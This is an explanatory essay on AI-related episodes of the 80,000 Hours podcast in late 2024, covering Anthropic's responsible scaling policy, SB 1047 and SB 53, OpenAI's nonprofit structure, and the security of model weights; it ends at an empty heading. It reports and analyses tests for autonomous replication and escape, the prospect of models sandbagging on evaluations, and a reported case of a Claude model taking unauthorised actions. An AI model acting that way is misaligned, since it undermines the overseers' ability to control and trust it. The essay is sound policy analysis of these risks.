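# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on AI, July to December 2024

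## The podcast, its guests and the situation at OpenAI

*The 80,000 Hours Podcast* is a series of long interviews, published with full transcripts, about the world's largest problems and what people can do about them. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that offers free research and career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. It is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. The first episode came out in June 2017, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the best ways of doing good). Rob Wiblin and Luisa Rodriguez hosted most of the episodes in the second half of 2024.

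Four guests in those six months gave different answers about who should keep the most powerful AI systems safe. Nick Joseph, of the AI company Anthropic, defended the safety policy his company had written for itself. Nathan Calvin, a policy lawyer, defended SB 1047, a California bill that would have put such precautions into law. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, explained what OpenAI's nonprofit parent stood to lose if the company, which makes ChatGPT, left its control. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wanted to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, so that less would depend on any central authority.

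All four were talking about the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. The companies nearest to it train frontier models, which are the most capable of their time and usually among the most expensive. Wiblin had heard that training one in early 2024 cost perhaps $100 million. The finished model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy can run and modify it. This is why the guests were interested in computer security. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that however much a developer restricts its own use of a model, all the dangers return if someone steals the weights and deploys them.

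People disagree widely about how large those dangers are. Those in the field call their personal estimate p(doom), the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. When Chan Loui asked Wiblin how much risk he saw in AGI, Wiblin put the chance of extinction, "one way or another", above 10%, though he thought it likelier that things would go extremely well. The economist Ezra Karger, another guest of the period, had helped run a 2022 forecasting tournament that covered these risks. According to 80,000 Hours' *2024 in review* (2024), the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that powerful AI would exist by then, so they mostly disagreed about what it would do. The tournament ended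 before ChatGPT was released, so its figures are best read as a record of opinion at that time.

### The episodes and who was on them

The period's episodes run from #191 to #211 in the archive. Twelve of the 21 deal with AI at least in part, and the others cover nuclear war, insect pain, ageing and housing. The list below follows 80,000 Hours' archive pages, *Meghan Barrett on upending everything you thought you knew about bugs* and the year-end review. For the three episodes in between, it follows the show notes by Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris in *80,000 Hours Podcast*.

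| No. | Released (2024) | Guest | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191, part 2 | July | Carl Shulman | How would AGI change government and society? |
| 193 | July | Sihao Huang | How advanced is China's AI, and how does China govern it? |
| 194 | July | Vitalik Buterin | Can technology that favours defence make AI safer? |
| 195 | August | Sella Nevo | Who might steal model weights, and how? |
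| 196 | August | Jonathan Birch | Which beings, AI included, might be sentient? |
| 197 | 22 August | Nick Joseph | Is Anthropic's safety policy up to the task? |
| 199 | 29 August | Nathan Calvin | What would SB 1047 do, and are the objections sound? |
| 200 | September | Ezra Karger | Why do experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk? |
| 201 | September | Ken Goldberg | What still holds robots back? |
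| 204 | October | Nate Silver | Where do effective altruists misjudge risk? |
| 206 | November | Anil Seth | What is consciousness, and could a machine have it? |
| 209 | November | Rose Chan Loui | What does OpenAI owe its nonprofit? |

Some of these episodes are only loosely about AI. Birch spent about twenty minutes of a two-hour conversation on AI sentience and brain simulation, and Silver's episode focuses on effective altruism.

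The release dates can mislead because interviews were sometimes recorded much earlier. Wiblin interviewed Joseph on 30 May and released the conversation twelve weeks later. Wiblin thought Google DeepMind had not yet published its own safety policy, and Joseph told him it had come out about a week before. Joseph described Anthropic's testing of Claude 3, the company's newest model that spring, but Anthropic had released a better one by August. His remark that Claude was still "pretty far" from a human software engineer was fair in May 2024 but has also become dated.

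Rodriguez interviewed Calvin on 19 August, when SB 1047 was still awaiting a vote in the State Assembly, and he said he was "cautiously optimistic" that it would pass. The Assembly had passed the bill by the time the episode, *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, was published on 29 August (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Rodriguez opened the episode with that news and added a summary of the bill's text as of 23 August, so the episode describes the bill at three slightly different moments.

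Joseph and Calvin also both defended something they had a part in. Joseph was head of training at Anthropic, with a team of more than 40 people, and worked under the policy he was praising. He said so at the start, and added that colleagues had designed it and knew its details better. 80,000 Hours had also contacted him years earlier, when he was working on robotics, and urged him to move directly into AI safety. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three advocacy groups that helped State Senator Scott Wiener turn a statement of intent into a detailed bill.

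Their testimony still has value. Joseph could describe how the tests fitted into a training run because he had planned around them, and he volunteered weaknesses that an outsider might have missed. But neither man was likely to conclude that his whole approach was a mistake, so the hosts had to make that case. Chan Loui, by contrast, ran a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, and had written about OpenAI's board with two colleagues there before the company announced its plans.

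No one who led the opposition to SB 1047 appeared on the show in these months (#191 to #211), nor did any of the critics Calvin named. He described the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as perhaps the loudest opponent. He also named the AI scientist Yann LeCun, Google, the trade association TechNet and the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi, who had cited a critical letter by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He singled out Jeremy Howard, an advocate of openly published models, as a critic he respected. Buterin distrusts central power, but according to Calvin he thought the bill reasonable.

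Rodriguez herself put the objections to Calvin, and she pushed him on some of them. When he argued that liability costs companies nothing if the risks turn out to be unreal, she called that dismissive, since testing and compliance cost money either way. On other points she clearly sided with him, and she found the claim that AI companies would leave California so implausible that it seemed to be in bad faith. An opponent of the bill would probably have disputed this, but none took part in the episode. Opponents had made their own case in June on a16z's podcast, where Midha and Harris (2024) discussed the bill in *California's Senate Bill 1047*, soon after the State Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1.

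### OpenAI's original structure

OpenAI was the background example for all of these conversations, because it had tried to solve the problem of trust with an unusual legal design. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI began in 2015 as a plain nonprofit for scientific research. Its founding certificate in Delaware gives its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, with a promise that the public will benefit. In its registration with California's attorney general, OpenAI went further and described its research as free of any need to generate a financial return. The Delaware wording is the legal purpose, and Chan Loui reads the California wording more as an aspiration.

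By 2019 OpenAI had raised only $130 million in donations towards a goal of $1 billion, and its leaders decided that charity would never pay for the research. They set up a limited partnership beneath the nonprofit, and employees and early investors could own a share of the partnership. Beneath the partnership was an operating company, OpenAI LLC, which took investment from Microsoft. OpenAI warned investors in the operating agreement that the company might never make a profit and that they would be wise to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

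Chan Loui counted five features of this arrangement that she thought OpenAI had put there to protect its purpose:

1. The nonprofit's board has complete control of the operating company. It exercises that control through a general partner, a legal entity that manages the businesses below it on the nonprofit's behalf.
2. The directors must serve the nonprofit's mission, which OpenAI stated publicly as the development of AGI that is "broadly beneficial".
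3. A majority of the directors must be independent. OpenAI defines that as owning no equity in the company, a narrow test. Sam Altman, the chief executive, held no equity at the time and sat on the board, yet he had other interests in OpenAI's partners, and Wiblin remarked that nobody would call him independent in the ordinary sense.
4. Investors and employees can earn only up to a cap, and the nonprofit receives whatever the company makes beyond it. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment. On $10 billion that comes to $1 trillion, which Chan Loui called "a pretty high threshold".
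5. Microsoft and the other investors lose their claim to profits and intellectual property once OpenAI reaches AGI, and the nonprofit's board decides when that has happened.

The fifth protection looks the strongest on paper but has the most obvious weakness, because there is no agreed test for AGI, which OpenAI defined roughly as AI smarter than humans. Microsoft would gain by insisting that AGI had not been reached, while the nonprofit would gain by announcing that it had. Chan Loui noted that Altman had recently suggested AGI might be a moving target.

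Neither Chan Loui nor Wiblin thought the design was a trick. She said a charity can own a business such as a spaghetti factory, pay tax on the income and spend the rest on its cause. Wiblin thought OpenAI would have become irrelevant if it had relied on donations alone, and Chan Loui agreed. OpenAI differed from other cases she had seen in the scale of the outside money, which came to dwarf the nonprofit parent. The other protections all depended on a board able to use the first. By the time of her interview, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control altogether, but the board's power had already been tested a year earlier.

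### The firing of Sam Altman and the departures of 2024

In June 2023, Altman cited the board's power to fire him as a reason to trust OpenAI, saying that this power was important and that no one person should be trusted. The board fired him on 17 November 2023. The directors said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave almost no detail. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman got his job back within five days of being fired. Of the four directors who had removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed the employees' letter after voting for the removal.

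Chan Loui attributed the letter partly to OpenAI's structure. OpenAI had moved the nonprofit's original employees into the for-profit side, where they held a financial interest in its success. She said they naturally wanted Altman back, and few people were left to stand up for the nonprofit. This is a reasonable account of their incentives, but it doesn't show how many signed for the money and how many out of loyalty, or from anger at a decision nobody had properly explained to them. 80,000 Hours attributed the directors' own removal to that failure to explain. Chan Loui also said people commonly assumed that their successors got the job because they were friendlier to Altman. She still hoped the new directors would use independent judgement, and Wiblin saw no reason to suspect their good faith.

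The next to leave were staff who worked on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI had created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned almost at once. In a warm farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the leadership about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May.

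Others left later and gave different reasons. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, went to Anthropic in August to focus on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) and said explicitly that OpenAI had not failed to support such research. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. Leike's statement is the most damaging because he ran the team in question and described a shortage he had dealt with himself.

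The podcast's guests said little about this. Chan Loui discussed the firing briefly and mentioned Sutskever only as the founder of a new company, which she imagined a truly independent nonprofit might back instead of OpenAI. She did not mention Leike or the Superalignment team, and Calvin did not discuss the departures. The show had covered the boardroom crisis earlier, in episode #176 with the AI entrepreneur Nathan Labenz. 80,000 Hours also revised its advice in 2024 on whether to work at a frontier AI company, partly in response to the "prominent departures at OpenAI".

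Joseph had left OpenAI in an earlier wave of departures. He joined its safety team after two rejections, and he recalled that about eight months later all of the company's safety team leads left, most of them to start Anthropic, and he went with them. Wiblin interviewed him less than two weeks after Leike's public criticism, but brought up the board's failed firing of Altman. He said that OpenAI had pointed to its board for years as what would keep it on mission, and that when the board acted, the staff and perhaps the investors in effect overruled it. Wiblin allowed that the board might have been wrong about Altman, but argued that power inside a company does not always lie where the organisational chart puts it. He told Joseph that he would rather not put all his trust in Anthropic's internal mechanisms either.

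## Nick Joseph's case for company safety policies

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), published in September 2023, tied the safeguards a model needs to the dangerous abilities it shows in tests. OpenAI published a similar policy that December and Google DeepMind did in May 2024, so all three leading companies had one by the time Wiblin interviewed Joseph. No law required the companies to follow their policies, and much of the interview is about how far anyone should rely on such promises.

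### How the policy worked in 2024

Anthropic borrowed the design from biological laboratories, which handle more dangerous organisms under stricter rules. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of precautions. Claude 3 was at ASL-2, which Wiblin called the "mostly harmless" category. Joseph explained to 80,000 Hours how a model would move up to ASL-3:

1. Anthropic names red-line capabilities, the abilities it considers too dangerous to create without stronger safeguards. One example is helping a person with no expertise to make a weapon that could kill many people.
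2. It writes easier tests, which Joseph called yellow lines. A model that fails them should be well short of the red line.
3. It repeats the tests during training, each time "effective compute" has risen about fourfold.
4. If a model passes, Anthropic either puts the ASL-3 safeguards in place or shows its board that the test was a bad one and writes a better one. If the safeguards aren't ready, it stops training the model or keeps it from the public.

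ASL-3 required two main safeguards. Security had to be good enough to stop criminals and other attackers without government backing. Before any release, the model also had to withstand experts' best efforts to get dangerous help from it. The capability tests used a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because anyone who stole the model could remove that training.

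Effective compute measures the combined progress from using more computing power to train a model and from finding better methods. If a new method gets the same accuracy from half the computing power, effective compute has doubled, even though the company has bought no more chips.

Anthropic wanted to set the yellow line at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the red line. If a model falls just short of the yellow line in testing, its effective compute can rise fourfold before the next tests, which leaves a safety margin of only 1.5 times. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought this too small, since abilities sometimes improve in jumps. Joseph said the step from Claude 2 to Claude 3 had been larger than the gap. He thought the gap was reasonable, but called it a judgement on which people could differ. He also admitted that Anthropic did not really know how far apart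 the two lines were.

In the tests for autonomous replication, for example, the red line is a model that can spread from computer to computer and keep running while people try to stop it. Anthropic tested for this indirectly, by giving Claude 3 several much simpler tasks in a controlled setting, each of which needed one of the skills involved. Wiblin recalled that a model would trigger a warning if it succeeded half the time. Joseph couldn't remember the exact figures, but he defended the reasoning that a real escape would take many steps in a row, so a model would have to be very reliable at each. A model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time completes five in a row about 3% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time.

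A model at the 50% threshold is a long way from escaping, but a little more training may be enough to get it there, because a developer can reward its successes and make them more frequent. Joseph said it is often easier to go from a 10% success rate to 70% than from zero to 10%, and that even 10% might be enough to build on. The threshold therefore looks much less cautious if someone keeps training the model.

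### Joseph's three arguments

Joseph liked the policy partly because people could accept it without agreeing about when danger would arrive. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects none at all can both accept a rule of the form "if a model can do this, we take these precautions". Wiblin asked whether the approach had persuaded any sceptics. Joseph said that some still saw no reason to think about it, but pointed to OpenAI and Google, which had adopted their own policies. Those companies had employed safety researchers for years, so their adoption is weak evidence that the approach persuades sceptics.

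The policy also delays expensive precautions until a model needs them. If the danger takes ten years to arrive instead of two, people can use the technology in the meantime. Wiblin worried that Anthropic would have to improvise in a hurry when the time came. Joseph answered that the yellow lines give warning and that the company was already practising. Testing Claude 3 had felt "kind of silly" to him because he was confident it was not catastrophically dangerous, but mistakes at that stage would do little harm. The tests took little computing power but a lot of staff time.

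His other argument was commercial. Anthropic can't sell an ASL-3 model without the safeguards, so its safety teams come under the same pressure as its product teams. About once a week, Joseph said, someone from a safety team asked him when the first ASL-3 model would arrive. About 8% of the staff worked on security. This is probably the best of the three arguments, but a company that can't earn money until it meets a standard has as much reason to relax the standard as to finish its safeguards.

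### Wiblin's objections

When Wiblin asked on Twitter what worried people about the policy, the most common answer was that Anthropic could drop it when it really mattered. The wording also left a lot undefined, such as how improbable theft had to be to count as "unlikely". One clause seemed to let Anthropic proceed with a dangerous model if a less careful competitor was getting too far ahead.

Joseph said the clause was a last resort for an extreme race. Anyone who wanted to skip the policy would have to persuade the board, the leadership and then the staff. He said he would refuse to train a model in breach of it, and he thought his own team would refuse if he asked them to. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, would eventually elect most of the board. Wiblin, thinking of OpenAI's board, was not reassured, and Joseph agreed that a lot depended on good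 faith. He said outsiders should trust Anthropic less if it changed the policy in a way that everyone thought silly and that really added risk.

Tests can also miss what a model can do. Joseph's biggest reservation about Anthropic's own policy was weak elicitation, meaning that researchers may not get a model to show the most it can do. If one researcher fails to draw out a dangerous ability, a better one may succeed the next day. Wiblin suggested that a future model might sandbag, or underperform on purpose to avoid restrictions. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try this first and do it badly enough for people to notice, though he said this was not certain. He also worried about unknown risks, because Anthropic can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of.

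Joseph had more trouble with safeguards that did not exist. At the higher levels, Anthropic would have to protect its weights from governments, and it acknowledged in the policy that nobody knew how to do this. Wiblin predicted that the policy would require a halt, no solution would arrive, competitors would carry on, and after months or years Anthropic would have to weaken the policy or become irrelevant. Joseph said Anthropic should pause, put all its effort into security and, if that failed, make the case publicly to governments and other companies. It might lose commercially, but he regarded that as one more risk a company runs. He expected the danger to be so obvious by then that governments would act. Wiblin conceded that he might be underestimating how people respond to a visible threat, but he still thought no company could solve this problem by itself.

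Wiblin and Joseph largely agreed about who should judge the results. Wiblin compared the policy to company accounts, which the law requires outside auditors to check. Joseph said he too would feel more comfortable with outside auditors, but in 2024 there were none with the expertise and the public's trust. He saw company policies as a way for legislators to learn what works, and he said strict requirements would ultimately need regulation, if only because some developers would have no policy. SB 1047 was one attempt to make such policies binding. Much therefore depends on whether companies follow their voluntary policies until a law replaces them.

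### Protecting the weights

Sella Nevo of the research institute RAND discussed security in more detail in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His team had interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, security firms and national security. He said model weights are an unusually attractive target because they concentrate at least hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and research, while running a stolen model costs very little.

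The team's RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), divides attackers into five increasingly capable classes: amateurs, professional hackers, organised crime, the routine operations of the most capable states, and those states' top-priority operations. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, at which a developer could probably keep that attacker out. The ASL-3 standard that Joseph described did not cover the two classes of state attacker. Nevo and his colleagues thought that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would require help from governments.

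Employees are a security risk even when no foreign government is involved. Nevo asked listeners to imagine a chief executive who is 98% sure that each of 50 people won't leak, and who lets all of them read the weights. If the 50 act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The 98% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why he wanted companies to give very few people access. It also supports Wiblin's view that Anthropic had made a promise it might not be able to keep.

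### When to pause

Joseph opposed pausing AI development in 2024. He thought only the most careful developers would agree to a pause, while the others continued. He also thought existing models had obvious benefits but no obvious catastrophic risks. If a company could later show that its model had a dangerous ability and that its safeguards had failed in testing, he thought that would be a far more convincing reason for everyone to stop.

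Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, had reached a similar conclusion in his July episode. He shared the worry that a voluntary pause would help the least concerned companies, and he also expected more political support for a pause once the danger was obvious. But his main reason was that a pause would be more valuable later. He expected progress to become much faster once AI could do AI research, when a few extra months could decide whether people kept control. Pausing early might also use up the willingness to pause again.

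Shulman's argument is the stronger of the two because it holds even if nobody needs persuading. Both men relied on companies or governments to recognise the right moment to stop, and then to stop, when the models were most valuable and the competition was fiercest.

### How Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic revised the policy eight times between the interview and July 2026. The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the notes on each version on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026).

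| Version | Added or clarified | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards | Autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for ASL-3; tests fixed in advance; the sixfold buffer; the three-month limit between test rounds, now six |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for AI research | Promise to define the next level's tests by the time a model reaches the current level |
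| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing of substance | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals | Promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Nothing of substance |
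| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | Nothing |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Nothing clear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Duty to disclose when a public Risk Report has redactions | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance |

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed the first version of its safety policy. One round of tests was three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of having missed much was low, but Joseph had worried about this weakness most, and it had appeared in the policy's first year.

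The March 2025 revision removed a promise Wiblin had described in the interview, that Anthropic would define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, or else pause. Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic announcement. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with weapons but could no longer rule this out. This is the best evidence for Joseph's case, since he had said the yellow lines would work this way.

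In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding more kinds of insider from the threats it covers. It argued that misuse of the weapons-related abilities was more likely to come from users who got round a model's restrictions than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable for that threat, but it doesn't address the problem in Nevo's calculation.

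The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. In the third version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It reasons that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Joseph had used this argument against an early pause, but Anthropic now applies it to the later pause that he had said the company should make.

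For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer have protection against states roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its internal AI development, and regularly check how its models behave. It still promises to delay such a model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have made a good case for their own safety. Otherwise the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, and they must publish their reasons. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Trust must also approve.

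In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, so the rules for models that accelerate AI research already matter. It based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not claim to have observed that level of acceleration from its current models.

Wiblin's prediction was close to what happened. Anthropic openly loosened requirements it doubted it could meet alone. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so there is no sign that it changed the rules to release a particular model. The Risk Reports also give outsiders more to examine than they had in 2024. But Joseph's commercial argument depended on a firm rule against selling models without safeguards, and Anthropic no longer has one. The company itself sets and grades the roadmap goals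 that partly replace that rule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met one of them, on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, almost three months early.

### Outside evaluators and delayed training

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had promoted such policies early on, examined one of the new reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the danger from misaligned models to be low, but listed among its limitations that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believed. In its review (October 2026), METR agreed with the low estimate as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would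 detect a higher risk. Joseph had admitted in 2024 that tests can miss things, and that problem was still unsolved.

Outsiders could at least see more of the evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Other evaluators get less access. This is much of what Wiblin had asked for, but a bank can't choose whether to have examiners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the arrangement as a voluntary commitment and says he wants the law to require embedded evaluators at all frontier companies.

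Anthropic also paused twice in 2026. In the summer it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving a Claude model taking unauthorised actions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that teams had to meet set criteria before they could go back.

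Amodei announced the second delay in his November essay. Anthropic put off the start of its next model's training from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models for the time being.

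These decisions support Joseph's claim that Anthropic could put safety ahead of speed when it needed to, but they did not come about in the way he had described. Anthropic says that incidents led to the first pause and a decision by its leaders led to the second. It did not attribute either pause to a model passing a test that required it to stop, so the leaders who chose to wait could have chosen to continue.

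Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, but he does want legislation. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of his proposals would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic had made much the same promise itself until February, when it decided that it could not keep the promise alone.

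## The case for legal enforcement: SB 1047 and OpenAI's nonprofit

The leading AI developers had already promised the White House, and governments at a summit in Seoul, that they would test their models for severe dangers and take cybersecurity seriously. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that SB 1047 would write those commitments into law, so that keeping them would no longer be voluntary and breaking them would have consequences.

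### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses in late August, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was about ten times what the largest models with known figures had used, and Rodriguez said no existing model qualified. The bill also covered versions made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

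The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the act would be a serious crime for a person. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

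A developer of a covered model had to:

- protect the model from theft, and be able to shut down every copy under its own control;
- write, publish and follow a safety plan, with tests specific enough for an outsider to check;
- keep the model from the public if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours;
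- let employees report dangers to the state without punishment, even if the company had broken no law.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum would be $10 million or $30 million, plus damages. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person or company would take to avoid harming others. To judge this, a court could look at how good a company's safety plan was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' plans.

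A company could still have rewritten its plan, as Anthropic later rewrote its responsible scaling policy. But the company would have had to publish the new version within 30 days, and its duty of reasonable care would have stayed the same.

Calvin thought that companies left to themselves would choose money and speed over safety, even if many of their staff cared about it. He called the bill modest because it didn't require licences or government testing, or impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of what companies spend on training, and defended the expense by comparing it to insuring a house that will probably never burn down.

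### The objections and Calvin's replies

The hardest argument was about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that a mandatory "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models. Calvin said she was wrong about the switch, and the bill's text supports him, because the shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled.

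Her other point is harder to answer. Developers also had to take reasonable care over versions that other people modified, and anyone who has the weights can remove a safeguard cheaply. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research company Answer.AI, argued in *What Policy Makers Need to Know About AI* (2024) that the law should therefore regulate how people use AI systems, not the release of models. Calvin asked Rodriguez to imagine that Meta tests a future model, finds that it can easily attack critical infrastructure, adds a safeguard and publishes the weights. He did not think Meta could disclaim all responsibility if someone then removed the safeguard and caused a catastrophe. The bill would probably have stopped some open releases, but only of very expensive models that their developers had found to be dangerous.

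Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, complained to Senator Wiener that the bill's changing thresholds would burden startups. Calvin answered that a company that can spend $100 million training one model can afford to test it. The final text let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum could change only with inflation. Calvin gave more weight to the worry that large developers would stop sharing the models that startups build on.

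Li also called the threshold arbitrary. Calvin compared it to a speed limit, which is also arbitrary but lets drivers know what is allowed. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Calvin had already conceded that the bill would miss some dangerous models. He doubted that any state law could contain a dangerous model that cost $10,000 to train, so he preferred to regulate the expensive ones. Newsom's objection about smaller models also conflicts with Ramaswamy's, because a law that included them would have covered more startups.

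Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. Rodriguez raised a similar worry, that supporters might spend their political capital on a bill that looked wrong within a year. Calvin replied that the computing power used for AI was growing so fast that a government that waited for clear proof would act too late. He thought political capital grew with use, and pointed out that Wiener had needed about three attempts to pass a simple bill on car break-ins.

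Critics such as Nancy Pelosi wanted Congress to act instead of California. Calvin also preferred a federal law, but he noted that Congress had failed for years to pass even a data privacy law. The bill also gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted. Newsom did not repeat the critics' objection, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

Marc Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz's cofounder, had argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest danger was China winning the race for AI, but he also wanted open-source AI to spread freely. Calvin saw a tension there, since China can download open models too. He accepted that heavy enough regulation could hold American companies back, but he didn't think rules that matched what they said they were already doing could.

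### The veto and the law that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Newsom then appointed an expert group, co-led by Li, which recommended in June 2025 that the state require more openness from developers. Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026.

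| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish, follow and take reasonable care | Publish and follow |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
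| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | All employees | Employees who work on safety risks |

SB 53 requires companies to keep their published promises but sets few requirements for how strong those promises must be. A company that weakens its plan has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back inadequately protected models. Calvin was right that a failed bill could prepare the way for another, but the new law lacks the duty of care that was central to his argument.

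Calvin had also urged other large states to act, and New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Opponents tried to block state laws at the federal level, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. In autumn 2026, a general federal override still existed only in draft bills in Congress.

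### Whether existing law was enough

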